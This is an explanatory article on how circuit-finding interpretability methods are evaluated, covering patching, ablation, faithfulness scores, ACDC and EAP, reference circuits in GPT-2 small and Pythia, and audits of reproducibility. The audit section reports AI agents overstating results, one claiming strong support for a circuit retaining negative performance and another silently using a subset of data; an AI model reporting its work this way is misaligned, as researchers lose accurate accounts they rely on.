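# Reference models and baselines in the evaluation of circuit-finding and interpretability methods

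## What a circuit is, and what a comparison adds to a result

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Much of the work on language models consists of finding circuits, small parts of a model that researchers claim perform most of the computation for one narrow task. Researchers now have many methods for finding circuits, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that alone includes thirteen. For most tasks nobody knows the right circuit in advance, so researchers test new methods on a few models that others have already analyzed, chiefly GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. They also compare the results with a circuit that someone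 has already described, a random piece of the network, or the output of an older method. How much a result proves depends heavily on that comparison because of how researchers define and score circuits.

### A language model as a graph

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) take their input from this stream and add their output back to it. The heads carry information from one position to another, and the MLPs transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

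Because every component adds to the same stream, the input to any component is the sum of what all the earlier ones have added. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with the components as nodes and an edge from each component's output to every later component that receives it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 156 heads and MLPs. There are so many edges because each earlier component has three edges to a head, one for each of the head's separate inputs. Two of these inputs, the query and key, together set the positions the head draws from, and the third, the value, sets what it carries over.

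A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out one task. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest subset that can do so, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that most work doesn't claim to have found it. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), whose circuit in GPT-2 small became a standard test case, worked with attention heads at particular token positions, not with MLPs. Other studies go down to single neurons.

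### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

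Activation patching is the basic experiment for finding out which components produce that preference. It takes two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, lays it out; a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. On the IOI sentence it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") sentence and record the logit difference.
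2. Run it on a corrupted sentence and save the activations, meaning the outputs of all the components. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". No name now occurs twice, and the model finds Mary and John about equally likely.
3. Run the clean sentence again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the value saved from the corrupted run, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.

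If the logit difference falls, for example from 3.5 to 1, the head carried information that depends on which name appeared twice. If the difference doesn't change, the head may have done the same thing on both sentences, had no effect, or had an effect that the rest of the model compensated for. The experimenter then repeats the third step for the next head. To test an edge, the experimenter changes what a single later component receives and leaves the other components' inputs unchanged.

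The logit difference suits this experiment because it is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that promotes names in general. It also behaves almost linearly, unlike probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like an improvement if it lowers the wrong answer's logit.

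The components that patching finds depend heavily on the corrupted sentence. Exchanging the two names throughout, so that Mary does the giving, changes the answer to "John" but keeps the indirect object first in the sentence. Patching then finds components that track the name but not its position. Changing only the giver to Mary changes both the indirect object's name and its position. Patching never finds components that respond to the sentence being English, or to the next word being a name, because they behave the same in every version. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a shared benchmark for such methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

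Putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case that the two tests can disagree. Suppose an output needs both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the first test finds both, but restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, so the second test misses both. If either A or B is enough, the second test finds both and the first finds neither. This redundancy occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

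### Ablation, and the faithfulness score

To test a whole circuit, researchers keep it and ablate everything else, which means removing the contribution of all the other components or edges. They have to replace what they remove, and they use three substitutes.

Zero ablation sets the outputs to zero. This value is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the average output over a set of prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and erases what varies. In every IOI sentence some name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the clue that the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Like activation patching, counterfactual ablation uses values from a matched corrupted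 sentence, but it replaces everything outside the circuit at once. Mueller and colleagues prefer it because each component then takes only values that the model actually produces.

None of the three ablations is best everywhere. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their search method on two tiny transformers built to carry out a known algorithm. It did poorly with counterfactual values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Seth and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so scores from papers that use different ablations can't be compared.

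Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under such an ablation. In the form that Mueller and colleagues use, with m for the logit difference,

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

Here m(full) is the score of the intact model, m(circuit) the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(empty) the score with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit −1 (because the corrupted sentences slightly favour the wrong name). Then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the empty circuit's score and the full model's. If the empty circuit had scored 2, the same circuit score of 3 would give f = (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5.

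Faithfulness can be above 1 or below 0. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits behind a model's answers to single exam questions, measuring performance by a difference in probabilities. On one question the full model scored −0.04, the model on the corrupted question −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. Faithfulness came to 2.15 because the denominator, the difference between the first two scores, was so small. On another question it came to −1.57. They propose a score that stays between 0 and 1 and penalizes a circuit for deviating from the full model in either direction.

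Some components work against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out can match the full model while also missing many of the components that help. In Wang and colleagues' results, the full circuit missed the model's logit difference by 0.46, while a smaller version without the opposing heads or the backups missed it by only 0.1, so the circuit that described less of the mechanism scored better. Size also matters, because a large enough piece of any model will behave like the model. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10%.

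### How the main methods choose edges

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, is a greedy search that starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's value with its corrupted one. It then measures how much further the model's output distribution moves from the original, usually by KL divergence. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit researchers had previously found by hand. The search needs a forward pass for every edge it tries, and the order in which it visits the edges can change the result.

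Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's activation between the clean and the corrupted prompt by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to a small change in that activation. If corruption would shift an activation by 2 units, and the logit difference falls by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is a fall of 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) give estimates for every edge. EAP then keeps the k edges whose estimated effects are largest in magnitude. The estimate is a rough substitute for real patching. On a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects and overstated them about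 twofold, based on the line of best fit.

EAP fails most clearly when the gradient at the clean activation is near zero but a larger change in the activation would affect the output, because it then gives the edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), runs the model on a series of blends between the corrupted and the clean prompt and averages the gradients. Five steps were enough in their tests. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges vanished once the experimenters removed the disconnected pieces, but EAP-IG's did not. Yet on IOI, measured by logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching effects passed 0.8.

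Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in the plain gradient estimate to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to curvature at the patched component. The leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. One extra backward pass computes it. When this term is as large as the original estimate, the estimate may have the wrong size or sign. A five-step version of their correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

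Learned-mask methods assign each edge or component a number between 0 and 1 and train all the numbers together, instead of scoring edges or components one by one. In Conmy and colleagues' adaptation of an older technique, Subnetwork Probing, a mask value of 1 keeps a component's clean activation, 0 substitutes the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Training rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalises every component kept. After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1, and the components with a value of 1 form the circuit. Joint training is useful because, as Wu and Barez note, the effect of corrupting two edges in the same run can differ from the sum of the effects of corrupting each separately. These methods require a training run and a choice of penalty weight. IBCircuit, a mask method in Seth and colleagues' library, trains for 1,000 rounds by default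 but needs no corrupted prompts.

### Why a score needs a comparison

A result supports a claim only to the extent that the result would be unlikely if the claim were false. For example, if a new method returns a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8, how impressive that score is depends on what a method that found nothing would score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method that works reaches a faithfulness score of 0.8 on 90% of tasks. If a method that does not work would reach it on 80% of tasks, the result favours the claim that the method works by only 1.125 to 1. A reader who initially gave the method a 50% chance of working should raise that to 53%. If a method that does not work would reach 0.8 on only 5% of tasks, the same result favours the claim by 18 to 1, and the reader should move from 50% to 95%. A sceptic who started at 10% would move to 11% in the first case and 67% in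 the second. The two cases differ only in how often a method that does not work would reach 0.8, and a faithfulness score reported alone gives no information about that.

Wu and Barez ran EAP-IG on single astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using a Llama model with 386,713 edges. On average, the method needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, before its circuits beat edges picked at random. Below that size, even a high score was no evidence that EAP-IG had found the mechanism. The problem seems to be the method rather than the questions, because Wu and Barez recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question with 1.3% of the edges by sampling many candidate circuits and keeping the best.

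A control applies the same analysis to something that contains no finding, to show what the score is when there is nothing to find. Picking edges at random is one control, and running a method on an untrained network is another. Many papers call such a control a random baseline, but it should have a different name from a comparison with a simpler method because the two serve different purposes. Scores vary between random circuits, so a single random circuit is a poor control. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) make the related point that a single discovered circuit is an estimate and needs an error margin, because an edge's measured importance varies with the prompts and corruptions in the sample.

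To test whether a circuit is correct, and not just better than chance, researchers compare it with a reference circuit that earlier work has described or that someone has deliberately built into a model. They count how many of the reference circuit's edges the method finds and how many other edges it wrongly includes. Only this comparison provides a right answer to check against, and it is only as reliable as the reference. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect, and that this approach cannot judge a method on tasks nobody yet understands, which are presumably where the method is most needed. Overlap between circuits can also mislead. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for two tasks, naming the country that a capital belongs to and naming the category that a thing belongs to. The circuits' nodes overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category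 circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

A baseline is a simpler or established method run on the same task and scored in the same way. It shows how much of the result could have been achieved with less effort, and it usually tests the claim that a new method is worth having. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, which had already outperformed two older techniques, and used circuits found by hand as the reference. EAP, which takes three passes through the model, recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two of the three tasks.

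## Why researchers keep using GPT-2 small and Pythia

To score a new circuit-finding method against a known circuit or an older method, researchers have to run it on the model that the earlier work used. This keeps a few models in use long after better ones have appeared. Researchers still use GPT-2 small because several of its circuits have already been described. They also use Pythia because EleutherAI published its training data and copies of the models saved throughout training.

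### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models OpenAI released. It has about 124 million parameters, though Mueller and colleagues list 117 million, the figure in OpenAI's original report. Its 144 attention heads are few enough for a researcher to patch each one and look at the results individually.

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 contains 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads, in seven groups with different functions. For example, the name movers copy the right name to the output, and the S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. Researchers then found circuits for the greater-than task (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), for three-letter acronyms ("CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer") and for choosing between "he" and "she". They also worked out how one attention head lowers the score of words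 that have already appeared, which they call copy suppression. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues had AI agents replicate ten well-documented results, including these five.

For some researchers, GPT-2 small's known circuits seem to matter more than how little compute it needs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) reports experiments run on H100 GPUs, which can handle models dozens of times larger than GPT-2 small. The paper still uses GPT-2 small for three of its tasks (IOI, greater-than and acronyms) because each has a reference circuit.

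Existing tools also make GPT-2 small easier to study. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, loads GPT-2 small and many other open models and lets the user read or overwrite activations during a run. In 2024 Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, and people can browse features like these on the website Neuronpedia. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines GPT-2 small's features on IOI, cites all three. A newcomer can now begin such a study without training an SAE or writing patching code.

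However, OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2 small. Without intermediate checkpoints or the full training text, researchers can't find out when the IOI circuit formed or how often a particular name appeared in training.

### Pythia and PolyPythias

Pythia is a suite of ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, that EleutherAI trained on the same public collection of mostly English documents, the Pile. Each model saw about 300 billion tokens, which is just under one pass through the Pile according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a study that uses the 160-million and 410-million models. EleutherAI also trained a second version of the suite on a copy of the Pile without duplicates, which is smaller, so the same number of tokens came to about one and a half passes.

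EleutherAI trained each Pythia model for 143,000 steps of roughly 2 million tokens each and saved 154 checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the schedule as one checkpoint before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every 1,000th step. Researchers can look for a circuit at any of these checkpoints and check what data the model had been trained on by then.

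Pythia's public training data allows experiments that nobody could run on GPT-2 small. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. They counted how often each token occurs in the Pile and divided Pythia's vocabulary into four bands by frequency. The task was to copy from earlier in the prompt, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. They ran ACDC three times for each band and three times for a control sample drawn from the whole vocabulary, in five models between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

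Circuits from different bands had different edges, but these may not reflect separate mechanisms, because the edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also returned different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC returns one of many circuits that would do equally well, which no one could have noticed from a single circuit in a single model.

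The original Pythia suite has one training run per size, so a finding about Pythia-160M might be an accident of that run. PolyPythias adds nine runs, each with a different seed, at each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). This brings the total at these sizes to fifty runs and adds about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the model's starting parameters and how documents are packed into training sequences. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the compute required, so the larger Pythia models still have only one seed each.

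Earlier releases of this kind were narrower than PolyPythias. MultiBERTs consists of 25 fully trained copies of BERT, with intermediate checkpoints for only five of them. Another group trained ten GPT-2 models in the small and medium sizes and saved 600 checkpoints of each. A third group trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B but has not made the checkpoints public.

### The newer models

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues used GPT-2 small and three newer models: Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, Google's Gemma-2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They wanted a range of sizes, families and abilities. They chose Qwen partly because it performs well for its size and few interpretability researchers had studied it. All three newer models date from 2024, so they are already two years old.

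Public SAEs are another reason to choose some of these models. Few academic groups can afford to train a good set for a model with billions of parameters. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2 2B, and a similar collection, Llama Scope, covers Llama-3.1 8B. A group that wants to work with features rather than heads will often choose a model that already has SAEs.

Researchers have also started using OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data and checkpoints are public, as Pythia's are. The institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's output that occur word for word in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers OLMoTrace among the methods for tracing behaviour back to training data.

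Researchers sometimes use a newer model to check results from older ones. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study of how GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B resolve conflicts between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. It also runs the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, and loads all three models through TransformerLens.

### How concentrated the research is

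Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has covered three model families, namely convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. They call it "a somewhat open question" whether the findings carry over to other kinds of model. But the GPT family includes far more than GPT-2 small.

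Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper calling for more research on training, that most circuit analysis studies one model, and often one checkpoint of it. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from another seed, or earlier in training. Stella Biderman led the work on Pythia, so she has a stake in this kind of research, but others describe the field similarly. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls most current work "ad hoc" and tailored to a fixed task and model.

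These judgements come from people who know the literature well, but they are not counts. The closest count comes from a neighbouring area. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on how transformers handle syntax, published up to July 2025, and recorded 3,074 results. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, BERT and its variants for 58%, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) for 62%. Only 13% of the studies compare models like BERT, which process text in both directions, with models like GPT-2, which process it from left to right.

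The review covers only syntax, and many of its papers have nothing to do with circuits, so its percentages don't apply directly to circuit research. They do show how a field can settle on one model. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance to its early availability, its strong performance and its suitability for many research questions. At least early availability and broad suitability also apply to GPT-2 small.

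Concentrating on a few models would matter less if researchers could predict which findings will carry over to others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when findings generalize. Without one, a result from GPT-2 small supports claims only about that model, and researchers have to test any wider claim model by model.

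### What audits of the research have found

A shared model makes results easy to check in principle, but someone still has to rerun the code. Bai and colleagues used an evaluation agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to check 30 interpretability projects. The agent checked whether the conclusions matched the results, whether the code ran and reproduced the reported numbers, and whether the findings held on new models or data. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

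The 90% figure is weak evidence of how many published findings are wrong. Only ten of the 30 projects were code repositories that human researchers had written to accompany papers. AI agents produced the other 20, ten by replicating known results and ten by investigating open questions. The criteria were also strict. A missing software package counted as a failure, and repeated code could too. A project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the evaluator.

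One published repository lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. Readers could not fully check the work in either case, though the results may well be right. The agents' projects had worse problems. An agent replicating the IOI circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the baseline performance. In the acronym task, an agent computed one measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The value was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset.

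Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, with one judge per project. They agreed with the evaluation agent on more than 80% of the checks. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that the judges found, plus 51 that they had missed. The judges took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three for the human-written repositories, which is longer than most peer reviewers spend running someone else's code.

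*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* describes similar trouble with one published study. The study's code was public but scattered over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes to run.

### What a shared model gains and costs

The clearest benefit of using the same models is that results can be compared. Syed and colleagues could compare EAP with ACDC on equal terms because both methods were run on the same models with the same reference circuits. A shared model isn't enough, though. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* represents its IOI circuits as edges and its acronym circuits as attention heads, and warns that the two units are not interchangeable. A circuit of 50 heads and a circuit of 50 edges have very different sizes, even in the same model.

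Small models also need much less compute. ACDC's edge-by-edge search can take about 32,000 runs in GPT-2 small. The Llama model in Wu and Barez's study has twelve times as many edges, and each run takes more compute because the model is larger. Using a small model also makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, for example, uses 30 random seeds.

Researchers are also more likely to find faults in the description of a circuit when they study it repeatedly. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that the IOI circuit fails on some harmless inputs, and work from 2026 showing that the circuits for individual IOI prompts fall into several families. These findings took years of work on a single task in a single model, and the original description might have gone unchallenged if every group had chosen a different model.

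However, methods may become tuned to the model that everyone uses. If dozens of groups test their ideas on IOI in GPT-2 small, the ideas they keep will be those that suit that task and model. Mueller and colleagues raise this danger when explaining their choice of tasks for MIB. They included two extensively studied tasks and two that were not, because progress on new tasks and models would confirm that earlier advances were real. It is unclear how far methods are already tuned in this way.

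The field's favourite reference models, GPT-2 small and Pythia, may have a kind of circuit that newer models lack. In GPT-2 and Pythia, every attention head computes its own keys and values. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit across six models. It reports that circuits in models with shared keys and values are concentrated in the same one or two heads across inputs and break cleanly under ablation, while circuits in models of the older design are spread out and change with the input. Six models are too few to settle the matter, since they also differ in their training data and much else.

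As AI agents do more of the research, famous circuits become worse tests, because an agent may have memorized the published result from its training data. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why the agent with the failed IOI circuit claimed success.

The other main drawback is that researchers can study only tasks the model can do. Mueller and colleagues measured how often each of their four models answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt. ARC is a set of four-option school science questions, with an easy and a harder version.

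| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Multiple choice | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Subtraction | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| ARC (easy) | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| ARC (hard) | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The multiple-choice questions in the second row are very easy. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour the box is, and offers four colours. GPT-2 small gets 6% of them right, while guessing would give 25%. It can score below chance because the test accepts only the right letter as the next token, and GPT-2 small presumably often continues with something that isn't an option. The same rule probably explains why Llama does worse than GPT-2 small on IOI. Wang and colleagues only compared the logits of two names, but here any word other than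 the correct name counts as an error, even if it continues the sentence sensibly.

On five of the six tasks, GPT-2 small shows almost no correct behaviour that a circuit could explain. Mueller and colleagues say a model should generally do a task well for a mechanistic analysis to be informative. They add that GPT-2 small may use different mechanisms from larger models even on tasks it does well.

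Researchers could now avoid this limit with modest extra compute. Qwen-2.5 0.5B is only about four times the size of GPT-2 small, yet it correctly answers all the multiple-choice questions and 73% of the easy science questions in ARC. But Mueller and colleagues were the first to investigate ARC with causal methods, so nobody had described a circuit for it. Researchers who move to a more capable model and a more realistic task usually lose the known answer they could check a method against.

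## Checking methods against circuits already known

Researchers can check a method against either a circuit that someone worked out by hand in an ordinary trained model or a circuit they chose themselves and built a model around. The hand-worked circuit comes from a realistic model, but its description may be wrong or incomplete. Building the model ensures that the description is correct, but the model is tiny and unlike the ones people want to understand.

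### How the IOI circuit works

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the main steps are:

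1. Previous-token heads act at "went", the word after the first "John", and record there that the preceding word was "John".
2. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
3. Induction heads also act at the second "John", but they attend to "went", which they find through the record that the previous-token heads left. They supply the same information about where "John" first appeared.
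4. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", collect the information stored there, and pass it to the name movers, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John".
5. Name movers also act at the final "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The circuit also has two negative name movers, which attend to names as the name movers do but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. The eight backup heads take over from the regular name movers. Three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and nine heads in the remaining classes bring the total to 26.

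Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends directly to chosen later components. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. After each step, they tested what the newly found heads do. To check that name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

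Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the word to avoid ("John") and the position to avoid (the fourth word), and that position matters more. The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they gave those heads' outputs a false position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

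Other parts of the description are less secure. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit and never ablated them when they tested it. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs therefore do something necessary that the circuit doesn't describe.

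### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. One was faithfulness, and the circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's. But a faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model has two identical pathways for a task and either one is enough, a circuit containing only one of them would score 100% on faithfulness.

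The completeness test is meant to catch this. It removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares the average logit differences F that remain:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

In the example with two pathways, let K be the pathway that the circuit contains. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the full model still performs the task through the other pathway, so the score is large. A complete circuit would have a small score for every K.

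There are too many sets of heads to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and all the scores were small. Then they built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that made the score worse, and found scores of up to 3.09. The full model's logit difference is 3.56, so for some kinds of damage the circuit's prediction is wrong by almost the size of the whole effect. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left them for future work.

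The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Because of the backup heads, removing one head may have no effect until others are also removed. A head therefore passes if removing it has an effect once the experimenter has removed some other set of heads. Every head passed, but the standard was lenient, since the weakest head changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Later researchers have tested such claims with formal statistical methods.

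Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. This is good evidence for the central claim about repeated names, though it reveals little about individual heads. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

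The description is therefore well supported in outline, which is enough for many purposes. But its details are doubtful, and scoring a method edge by edge depends on them.

### The Greater-Than and Docstring circuits

Two other circuits found by hand often serve as references. Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the Greater-Than circuit in 2023. In their account, early components respond to the "17" in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and late MLPs raise the scores of larger numbers. The measure is the total probability of the numbers above 17 minus the total probability of the rest. The corrupted prompts use "01" as the starting year, so almost any continuation is valid.

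Heimersheim and Janiak described the Docstring circuit the same year, in a model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The prompt contains a Python function with arguments such as "state, size, shape" and documentation that has already covered "state" and "size", so the model should continue with "shape". They measured how often the model gave the right argument name the highest score.

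These tasks share the features that make IOI convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work provides a circuit to compare with. Another reason is that GPT-2 small sometimes gets the task wrong. In the paper's run, the model was right 79.7% of the time.

### Scoring a method by the edges it recovers

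Conmy and colleagues used these circuits to test ACDC. They checked how it classified each edge in the model, as inside or outside the circuit, and treated the hand-found circuit as correct. For example, suppose a model has 100 edges and the reference circuit contains 10 of them. If a method returns 12 edges, 8 of which are in the reference, it has missed 2 reference edges and included 4 that are not in the reference.

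- The 8 correct edges are true positives. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is 8/10, or 80%.
- The 4 wrong edges are false positives. The false-positive rate is 4/90, or 4.4%, because 90 edges lie outside the reference.
- Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, which is 8/12, or 67%.

A more lenient threshold would return more edges and raise both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran each method at many thresholds, plotted the first rate against the second, and measured the area under the curve (AUROC). A method that ranks every circuit edge above every other edge scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

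By this measure, ACDC did better on IOI and Greater-Than than two older techniques, Subnetwork Probing and head importance scoring, which uses gradients to rank components. But ACDC's results varied with the settings, and Conmy and colleagues describe the method as "not robust". On IOI it did worse when set to preserve the logit difference than when set to preserve the whole output distribution.

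AUROC can be high even when most of the returned edges are wrong. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges out of about 32,000, so a false-positive rate of 5% means about 1,550 wrong edges, more than the whole reference circuit. A method can also achieve high precision by returning very few edges. All 68 edges that ACDC returned on Greater-Than were in the reference, but this doesn't show how many reference edges ACDC missed.

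The known circuits can also be wrong. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. A method therefore scores lower for finding a real edge that the human researchers overlooked. It also scores lower for leaving out the negative name movers, which ACDC never found when it was set to preserve the logit difference. This is unsurprising, since removing a component that lowers the logit difference looks like an improvement on that metric.

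Bai and colleagues suspect that AI agents have memorized famous circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) offers some support for this, reproducing a GPT-5 response that describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit and lists particular heads by number. The response misstates how S-inhibition works and credits the circuit to Anthropic, though Wang and most of his colleagues worked at Redwood Research.

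### How the ablation changes the answer

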